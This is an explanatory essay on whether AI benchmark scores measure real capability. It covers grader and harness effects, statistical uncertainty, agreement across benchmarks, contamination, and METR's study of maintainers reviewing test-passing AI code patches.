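# Whether AI benchmark scores track real-world capability, and who validates the graders and pass marks behind them

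## What does a benchmark score measure, and what would make it valid?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grading method, used to give AI systems scores that people can compare. Most of these systems are language models, programs that read and write text in small units called tokens. Many now work as agents, running commands, opening files and searching the web over many steps before they produce a result. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, buyers use them to choose between products, and governments use them to judge what a new system might make possible.

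A score of 60% depends on the model, but also on the software around it, the tasks somebody picked and the rule somebody wrote for what counts as success. Following a single task from start to finish shows where those choices affect the score.

### From a task to a score

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used programming benchmark of 500 tasks. Each task is a real problem that someone reported in a popular Python project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model gets the report and a copy of the project, and has to change the code to fix the problem.

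Someone has to choose each benchmark problem and write the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. Prompts differ even for very simple benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, found a different prompt template in each of four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. When it varied the prompt and the amount of randomness in one model's answers, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance alone could produce a spread of that size.

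The harness usually matters more. This is the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it tools and limits, and collects its output. The part that drives an agent is often called the scaffold. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold alone changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, two models from 2025. The interface used to connect to the model can also affect the score. The developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and a standard one on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Infrastructure trouble can also keep some tasks from running, and OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models for this reason.

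The output is a patch, a set of edits to the code. The patch goes to the grader, which is whatever is used to judge how good an output is. Here the grader is a program that runs the project's tests. On other benchmarks it is an answer key, a person, or a second language model, called a model grader. Model graders often use a rubric, a written list of criteria.

A benchmark score also depends on the pass mark, the rule that separates a pass from a fail. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a patch passes on SWE-bench Verified only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking any others. A patch that fixes nine of ten failing tests therefore scores zero, the same as no patch. Anthropic mentions alternatives such as weighted schemes, in which the combined marks have to reach a threshold, and recommends partial credit for tasks with several components.

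Finally, the evaluator combines many results into one number. If the model gets several attempts at each task, the evaluator can count the task as passed when any attempt succeeds, or only when all of them do. A model that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time, but will succeed on all three only about 42% of the time. Taking a plain average over tasks is also a choice, since it gives a one-line fix the same weight as a change across twenty files.

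These choices can account for most of a score. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where the answer key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that other tasks involved randomness that made their results impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding faults that lowered its own model's score, but rejecting 96.12 was still a grading error.

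### Validity and reliability

People read a score for fixing old Python bugs as a sign of something wider, such as skill at programming. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports claims about that wider ability. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use GSM8K to show how a benchmark score leads to a claim about an ability. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. People then use the matches to support a claim about reasoning. Keller, Steed and Bergman make the same distinction in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They say that accuracy at answering math problems needs an argument before it can be treated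 as a measure of mathematical reasoning.

One way to check whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, borrowed from the social sciences, is to see how its scores correlate with those of other benchmarks. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank models in much the same order, and their rankings should resemble each other more than either resembles the ranking on a reasoning test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ-accuracy, a popular measure of bias, ranks models more like the reasoning benchmarks do than like the other bias benchmarks do. A weak correlation between two tests of the same concept doesn't necessarily mean that either is invalid, because a vague concept can have several sides and each test may legitimately measure a different one.

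A blunter method is to remove something the ability requires and see whether the score falls. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues did this in *Mirage* (2026) with benchmarks that ask questions about images. They trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out test questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, by picking up cues in the wording and structure of the questions. Four frontier models tested without images on six other benchmarks kept, on average, 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore poor evidence of an ability to read X-rays, though these results don't prove that frontier models ignore images when they get them.

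Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. It is easier to establish than validity, which is perhaps why people sometimes confuse the two. The airline part of τ-bench shows that a score can be reliable without being valid. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the rules and refuse. The grader passes the agent if it has made no improper change to the booking. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent which returns empty responses passes every such task. It scores 38%, ahead of the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model of the time. The empty-response agent would score 38% every time the test was repeated, but that score is worthless as a measure of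 customer service.

A benchmark has predictive validity if systems that score higher on it also do better at something outside the test, such as helping users finish their work sooner or writing code that a company keeps. This differs from construct validity, because a score might forecast an outcome quite well even if no one can say which ability it measures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, therefore asks evaluators in its *Best Practice* (2026) guidance to record whether a benchmark measures the ability directly, is conceptually related to it, or predicts an outcome of interest.

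### When the grader is wrong

All of this assumes the grades are correct, but graders make mistakes. They can pass an output that should fail (a false positive), such as a patch that satisfies an incomplete set of tests but leaves the bug in place. They can also fail an output that should pass (a false negative), such as the answer 96.12 on CORE-Bench.

The usual way to check a model grader is to have an expert grade the same outputs. Suppose both grade 100 outputs, and take the expert to be right. (The numbers are invented.)

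| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model grader passes** | 76 | 10 (false positives) | 86 |
| **Model grader fails** | 4 (false negatives) | 10 | 14 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The model grader passed half of the 20 outputs that the expert failed. The two still agree on 86 of the 100 outputs, mainly because most of the outputs were good. A grader that passed every output without reading it would agree with this expert on 80.

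Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The psychologist Jacob Cohen devised it for situations in which two people sort the same cases, and his first table, as *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* recounts, showed two clinical psychologists assigning diagnoses. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each kept their own pass rate but passed outputs at random. In the table, both would pass an output 0.86 × 0.80 = 68.8% of the time and both would fail it 0.14 × 0.20 = 2.8% of the time, for a total of 71.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716), or about 0.51, which means the graders achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The grader that passes everything has a kappa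 of 0.

Kappa doesn't show whether a grader is too lenient or too strict. If the 10 and the 4 in the table were swapped, the grader would go from too lenient to too strict, but kappa would still be 0.51. The direction of the errors matters a great deal for a benchmark. In the table, the true score is 80%, but the reported score is 86% because ten false positives raise it and only four false negatives lower it. With ten of each, the reported score would match the true one even though a fifth of the grades would be wrong.

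### Sampling error

Even with a perfect grader, a benchmark score is uncertain because the tasks are a small sample of those its makers might have used. Miller (2024) explains how to calculate this uncertainty in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For 60 passes in 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many tasks.

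Running the same tasks again averages out the randomness in the model's answers but does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the selection of tasks. In Miller's example, tasks are graded pass or fail and range evenly from very hard to very easy. A second attempt at every task cuts the variance of the score by a third, and more attempts can cut it by at most two thirds in total.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, but often they are not. DROP, a reading comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions. When Miller accounted for this on real data, the standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gives.

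Whether this uncertainty matters depends on what the score is for. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The interval for the wider universe is larger, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly across the wider universe. Neither interval accounts for a faulty grader or a test of the wrong thing, so an error bar would not reveal the problem with the do-nothing agent's 38%.

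### Three claims in one number

People often report a benchmark result with a sentence like "The new model does 60% of software engineering tasks, ahead of its rival." That sentence contains three claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

The most modest claim is that the system got 60% on this benchmark. Good records are enough to support it: the model version, the harness and its settings, the tasks that actually ran, the grader, the pass mark and the number of attempts. These let somebody else repeat the run. The claim that the model *solved* 60% of the tasks also needs a check on the grader's errors.

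To show that one system is better than another, both must be tested on the same tasks with the same grader and pass mark. Whether they should also share a harness depends on the question. A common harness isolates the effect of the model, while the best available harness for each shows what each can do. The difference in scores must also be larger than sampling error. Suppose one model passes 60 of 100 tasks and the other passes 68. If these are treated as two separate results, the gap is 8 points with a margin of error of about 13, so it could be due to chance. But suppose the higher-scoring model passed 10 tasks that the other failed, and failed only 2 that the other passed. Miller recommends using these paired differences, which reduces the margin to about 7 points and makes the gap distinguishable from chance.

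A benchmark can rank models correctly even when its absolute scores are misleading. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) discusses the example of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed intact. The original scores were therefore a good guide to which model was better, but a poor estimate of the error rate on new images. Rankings can still be wrong if a grader is more lenient with some models than with others, so evaluators need to check for this.

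The claim that the system can do 60% of the real work is by far the strongest, and the score provides only a small part of the support it needs. Freiesleben and Zezulka express the general point as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement (M) supports an inference (I) only together with assumptions (A), and a more ambitious inference needs more of them. For SWE-bench Verified, the assumptions are roughly that the 500 problems are a fair sample of what software engineers do, that a project's maintainers would accept a patch that passes the tests, and that the agent would have the same tools and information at work as it had in the harness. The 500 problems, however, all come from public Python projects and all came with tests that could check a solution. If any of these assumptions is false, the 60% doesn't describe the real work, however carefully the evaluator measured it. The most direct evidence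 comes from giving the output to the people who would have to use it and counting how much of it they keep.

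## Do scores on different benchmarks agree, and do they carry over to new tests?

Comparing benchmarks with each other is much faster and cheaper than counting how much of a model's work people keep. If scores were mostly noise, or mostly a product of each benchmark's quirks, a model's rank on one benchmark would not predict its rank on another well.

A model's rank on one benchmark is a fairly good guide to its rank on another. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks in its collection and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other. Benchmarks on different subjects, such as mathematics and coding, agreed nearly as well as benchmarks on the same subject.

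Epoch AI points out that some of this agreement is easy to get because the models differ so widely. Results on one of the tests run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two correctly. Someone choosing a model usually wants to compare several released within a few months of each other, and rankings of those models can differ more between benchmarks.

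### One number for many benchmarks

If benchmarks largely agree, their scores should combine into a single estimate of ability. Combining them is hard because models have often been tested on different benchmarks. Old benchmarks become too easy to separate new models, and new ones are too hard to separate old models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this with a formula that puts models and benchmarks on the same scale:

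score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α, determines how fast scores rise around that point, and is higher when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. A model whose capability is half a unit above the difficulty would score 62% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and 88% on one with a slope of 4.

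Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that most closely reproduced those scores. Models tested on several benchmarks help place those benchmarks on a common scale. For example, Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 mini scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19% on FrontierMath, so its capability lies above the difficulty of OTIS Mock AIME and below that of FrontierMath. With enough of these links, two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common.

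The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the public version of this method, and by mid-2026 it combined 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, only differences between models can be interpreted. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even with no change in the models.

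On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81% of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues also checked it against time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the tasks it can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line to about 60% of METR's models and used it to predict the rest. Estimated capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were less accurate than guessing the average for every model. Pooling scores evidently removes a good deal of noise.

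A single number doesn't fully explain the scores, though. In the formula, a more capable model scores higher on every benchmark, so every benchmark should rank the models in the same order, but the actual rankings differ. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns with principal component analysis, a technique that finds the combinations of scores along which models differ most. One general dimension accounted for about half the variation. A much weaker one, on the border of statistical significance, separated models that were good at agent tasks but poor at vision and mathematics from the rest. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models.

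### Ability or size?

Larger models do better at almost everything, so a "general capability" extracted from benchmark scores might be little more than an indirect measure of size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that two established methods have this problem.

Factor models, which come from psychology, treat each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to that test. They leave out model size because people have nothing comparable, so the largest "ability" they find in language models tends to track the number of parameters, the adjustable values that make up a model. Scaling laws, which come from computer science, predict performance from size or computing power. A recent variant condenses benchmark scores into a few components, the largest of which also tracks size, and uses them to predict new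 scores. It doesn't allow for error, so the effect of a confusing answer format ends up in the ability estimates.

Kearns combines the two. Size influences several hidden abilities, as in a scaling law, and the abilities produce the scores with some error, as in a factor model:

B′ = L[w log n] + E

n is the number of parameters, w is how strongly size affects each ability, L is how much each test depends on each ability, and E is the error. B′ is the set of scores after correcting for guessing and the S-shaped curve.

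The data came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, which tested openly available models with the same public software. Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles ranging from tracking shuffled objects to spotting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between the parts was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 once Kearns removed the effect of model size, so size explains some of the agreement but far from all of it.

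An ordinary factor model gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. Kearns's version, which has an S-shaped curve and a size term, gave three sizeable factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. They correspond loosely to simple listing and parsing, to reasoning with some feel for meaning, and to keeping track of many steps. The curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, because a version with the curve but no size term gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). Kearns's conclusion that the general factor was a stand-in for size therefore doesn't follow from the results, although adding size did improve the standard measures that weigh fit against complexity.

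Kearns then tested whether the abilities carry over to a new test. The method estimated them from 18 parts, learned how they relate to the lower 80% of scores on the remaining part, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for the scaling-law variant and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The advantage over the scaling-law variant was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single part. The more useful result is that both methods predicted much better than size alone, so scores on some puzzles help predict scores on others. But all the puzzles come from one multiple-choice benchmark, and many of the models are closely related. Earlier researchers who used the same leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates.

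### Rankings that survive when scores don't

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that people have focused on accuracy figures when the main scientific product of benchmarks is rankings. Rankings often carry over to a new dataset even when accuracy figures don't, as happened with the rebuilt ImageNet test set.

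The evidence comes mostly from image recognition. Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, as on the far larger ImageNet. A more demanding experiment used ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that researchers made as unlike ImageNet as they could while matching its size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

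Hardt does not think this stability extends to language models. All the ImageNet contestants trained on the same data, whereas developers of language models choose their own and often keep it secret. One model may therefore beat another because it trained on more material resembling the test. When many benchmarks are combined into one ranking, adding weak models to the comparison can also change the order at the top.

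If unequal preparation is the problem, one remedy is to prepare every model equally. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models the same additional training for each of 24 benchmarks and then tested them. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. With the additional training, the average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ranked about 88% of model pairs the same way on average, up from about 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

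Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models by how well they predicted text written in 2025, which no developer could have trained for because every model in the study had already been released. Agreement between this ranking and the benchmark rankings rose from 0.48 to 0.74.

This is good evidence that unequal preparation had been distorting the rankings. It is less clear what the more consistent rankings represent. The main dimension that remained rose with the computing power used in training, so Kearns's worry about size applies here too. Zhang and colleagues say they measure a model's potential, which matters to a company that plans to train the model further, but someone who will use it as released needs the ordinary score. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, some commercial developers don't readily let outsiders train theirs, and many newer benchmarks come without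 training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers a form of preparation that needs no training set, and this also brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, closer together.

### Eight models on two versions of FrontierCode

When a benchmark is updated, current models' scores on the old and new versions can be compared. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, runs FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades code against criteria written by the maintainers of open-source projects. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares eight models on the new version and on version 1.1, each at its best reasoning effort. The ranks and differences below are calculated from its scores.

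| Model | Version 1.1 | Rank | Version 2.0 | Rank | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 1 | 45.5% | 1 | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 2 | 42.8% | 2 | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 3 | 23.9% | 6 | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 4 | 28.6% | 3 | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 5 | 26.3% | 4 | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 6 | 24.3% | 5 | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 7 | 17.7% | 8 | −26.5 |
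| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 8 | 19.3% | 7 | −24.6 |

Cognition made the test harder, and every score fell. The reference solutions change 89% more lines of code, and there are 43% more criteria that a solution must meet to avoid a score of zero. But the drops varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 lost a sixth of its score and Kimi K3 lost 60%, so subtracting a fixed amount from the old scores would not have predicted the new ones.

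The ranking was much more stable. SWE-2 moved three places and five other models moved one place each, so the squared rank changes total 9 + 5 = 14. For eight models, that gives a rank correlation of 1 − (6 × 14)/(8 × 63), or about 0.83. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 24 kept their order. The correlation estimate is imprecise because there are so few models, with a rough 95% interval from 0.3 to 0.97. This is also an easy test of whether rankings carry over, because the same company built both versions by largely the same method.

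Even with a correlation of 0.83, two models can change places, which matters to a buyer who chose SWE-2 because it came third. SWE-2 was 2.4 points ahead of Grok 4.7 on the older tasks and 4.7 points behind on the newer ones. In Epoch AI's formula, a higher difficulty and a steeper slope would lower all the scores and spread them out, but could not change the order of two models. We can't tell from the scores alone why the order changed. SWE-2 may be weaker on large changes than on small ones, or its training may have suited the older tasks particularly well. Chance may also have played a part, and Cognition's table has no error bars to help judge that.

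### Contamination and tuning to the test

Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data. A model trained on the answer can reproduce it without being able to solve the problem, which raises its score without improving its ability. This can happen without developers intending it, because many benchmarks are public and models train on enormous amounts of web text.

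Little is known about how much contamination adds to any particular commercial model's score. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most models have no public figures on the overlap between their training and test data. Outsiders can't measure the overlap directly because they don't have the training data.

Tuning to a test is subtler, and there is better evidence about it. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish contamination from "training on the test task", which means training on material relevant to a kind of test but not on the test itself. They don't regard this as cheating, but it can badly distort comparisons. On MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, newer models seemed to do better than older ones of the same scale. After equal training on the task, old and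 new models of the same scale performed about equally well. The apparent progress over several years at a given scale on that benchmark was largely due to better preparation for the test.

Developers can systematically select training data that resembles a benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a simple program to recognise the top 10%, and uses it to filter the training data. A model trained this way may be better at the kind of task in the benchmark, but that doesn't mean it has improved equally at everything the benchmark is supposed to represent. The text-only model that outscored radiologists on chest X-ray questions is an extreme case of this gap.

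Developers can also raise a published score by choosing which results to publish. Kearns cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that selective reporting had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard. Epoch AI tries to limit this in its index by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It acknowledges that the index will still overestimate a model that has been tuned to do well on the tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune more aggressively. If so, the gap between those models and the leading proprietary ones is wider than the index suggests.

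### Agreement between tests and success at work

Tuning a model heavily to one benchmark should make its score there disagree with its scores on the others, but tuning it heavily to all the popular benchmarks would raise those scores together and keep the correlations high. This is one reason agreement among benchmarks can't show that they predict real work.

Another is that benchmarks share features that jobs lack. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) observes that most benchmarks set narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug or solving a mathematics problem. Jobs are messier and more open-ended. Cognition reports from its experience with Devin that models follow careful specifications very well but struggle to infer what a user wants or to respect unwritten constraints. Cognition has a benchmark to promote, but its claim is plausible. If most coding benchmarks supply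 careful specifications, they could agree perfectly and still all miss this weakness.

Whether high scores should carry over to untested work depends on why scores on different benchmarks agree. Epoch AI describes two possible reasons. A single deep ability may underlie all the scores, so that improving it improves everything, including work that no benchmark covers. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers may work on all of them at once because customers want them all. In that case, a rise in every benchmark would be no reason to expect progress on a task that developers had neglected.

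Scores would look much the same whether models had one general ability or many separate ones. The uneven profile of Claude models and the money developers spend on specialised training data are both weak evidence for separate abilities. However, Epoch AI reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game it has not disclosed, which developers are unlikely to have trained on. Models also rebuild large software packages nearly as well in obscure programming languages as in common ones, so some ability clearly transfers. In August 2026, Epoch AI still listed the reason for the correlations between benchmarks as an open question, and the idea that a point on its index might correspond to some amount of revenue was only a hope.

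## Would software maintainers accept the code that passes a benchmark?

Maintainers decide which changes go into an open-source project. When a contributor proposes a change, called a pull request, the maintainers merge it, ask for revisions or turn it down. They consider whether the change works, whether it follows the project's conventions and whether other people will be able to read and maintain it. The tests behind SWE-bench Verified check only whether a change works.

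Epoch AI notes that maintainers merged a human fix for each of the benchmark's 500 problems, which come from 12 projects. Most are small. In the breakdown that the benchmarking company Vals AI uses, 455 would take a person less than an hour.

### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026 METR published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, for which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one maintains Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one maintains pytest, a testing tool. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

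The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. METR told them that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. Hiding authorship matters because some maintainers have come to resent AI contributions. Complaints about *AI slop* are now common enough to have their own research literature, including *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026). Reviewers could still sometimes have guessed from the style whether a person or an AI wrote a patch.

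Some of METR's choices favoured the models. It removed leftover debugging files from their patches and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests because nobody had told the models to write any.

Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, and used the 31 to check that assumption. These 31 patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one issue. METR hadn't chosen the 31 at random, but correcting for errors at that rate barely changed the results.

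### Dividing by a human baseline

Code review is partly subjective, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is bad. METR checked how strict its reviewers were by also giving them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A score of 100% therefore means that the model's patches were accepted as often as the human ones.

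Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 63 of the 95 issues, or 66%. If maintainers accepted 32 of those 63 patches (an invented figure, to keep the arithmetic simple), the acceptance rate would be 32/95, or 34%, which is 32 points below the test score. Dividing that 34% by 68%, the share of human patches that maintainers accepted, gives 50% and shrinks the gap to 16 points. The test score needs no such adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

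This correction assumes that every human patch deserved to be merged, that reviewers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they sometimes do, the adjusted figure overstates the models' performance. But reviewers may also have accepted some human patches because they recognised them as code already in their project. In that case, 68% is too high and the adjusted figure understates the models' performance.

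The baseline is also imprecise because it is based on only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

### How large the gap is

Averaged over the five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards, with a standard error of 2.7. The models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%, so the maintainers must have accepted patches in roughly 21% of attempts. Dividing by the 68% baseline raises that to about 31%. The baseline comes from a small sample of human patches, so the size of the adjusted gap is uncertain, but it would still be about 18 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 points with a baseline of 81%.

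Reports of the result give the rejection rate either before or after adjusting for the baseline, and the two are easy to confuse. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) used the unadjusted rate when it reported that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of the test-passing patches, depending on the model. METR's own summary, that maintainers would not merge roughly half, uses the adjusted rate. Calculated from the totals, the average rejection rate is a little over 60% before the adjustment and about 45% after it.

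The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the large gap there may reflect that reviewer's strictness as much as the project itself.

### Why maintainers said no

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches had poor code quality, which covers bad style, verbosity and ignoring the project's standards. Others broke other parts of the project, and some didn't correctly fix the problem even though they had passed the tests written to check the fix.

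Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that style comes down to a maintainer's opinion, so many of the code-quality rejections may be subjective. Some no doubt are, but the same reviewers also judged the human patches, so the baseline accounts for their tastes. Rejections of fixes that don't work also have little to do with taste.

METR also checked whether reviewers were rejecting patches that were almost finished. It counted a patch as a success if it passed the tests and the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches cleared this fairly low bar. The unadjusted gap between test scores and maintainers' judgments fell from 34.9 points to 23.8, so near misses account for about a third of it. The models' adjusted scores were still roughly half their test scores. This implies that more than 40% of the AI patches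 that passed the tests fell short of the 80% mark, compared with about 15% of the human ones.

### Weak evidence that the gap is growing

Newer models did better on the tests, but their acceptance rate seemed to rise more slowly. After adjustment, the acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year less than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. When METR dropped GPT-5, the one model that hadn't been state of the art on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. For the scikit-learn patches, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score. METR calls this evidence only suggestive, which seems right.

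The gap in points between test scores and maintainer acceptance also tends to widen as test scores rise, even if maintainers accept the same share of passing patches. The oldest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed the tests on 30 issues, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63. If maintainers had accepted 55% of each model's passing patches, after adjustment, the gap would have grown from 14 points to 30.

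*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, went much further than METR and concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compared several trend lines by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its acceptance rate from the others. A flat line had the smallest error (0.0100, against 0.0129 for METR's rising line). Five data points are too few to support the post's conclusion. A flat line has the fewest parameters to estimate, so it often has the smallest error when data are scarce. Here its error was even smaller than that of the line with a single step up, which the post favored as a description of the chart. A yes-or-no acceptance rate also hides some progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly moved, but many patches went from failing the tests to having only code-quality problems.

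METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons, here at a 50% success rate.

| Model | Issues passed by tests, of 95 | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

The benchmark's tasks are too similar in length for these estimates to be precise, and METR had to extrapolate to get them. Still, GPT-5 ranks second when judged by the tests but is level with the weakest model when judged by the maintainers. METR found its code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. This is a hint that model rankings may change when a reviewer looks at things the tests ignore, even though they often hold from one benchmark to another.

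### What follows from the study

The models had one attempt each and got no feedback from reviewers. Human contributors usually get comments and revise, so the study compares a model's first draft with a standard that people often need several drafts to reach. METR says it isn't claiming the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and expects better prompting would fix many of the quality problems.

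The reviewers also worked without continuous integration, the software that normally runs tests and style checks on every proposed change. METR couldn't provide it for old versions of the projects, so it told the reviewers that the patches had passed automated tests. The lack of these checks could have made them more suspicious or caused them to miss faults, and it is hard to say which effect was stronger. The patches all came from one harness, an older version of Epoch AI's, which tended to give lower scores than developers reported for their own models.

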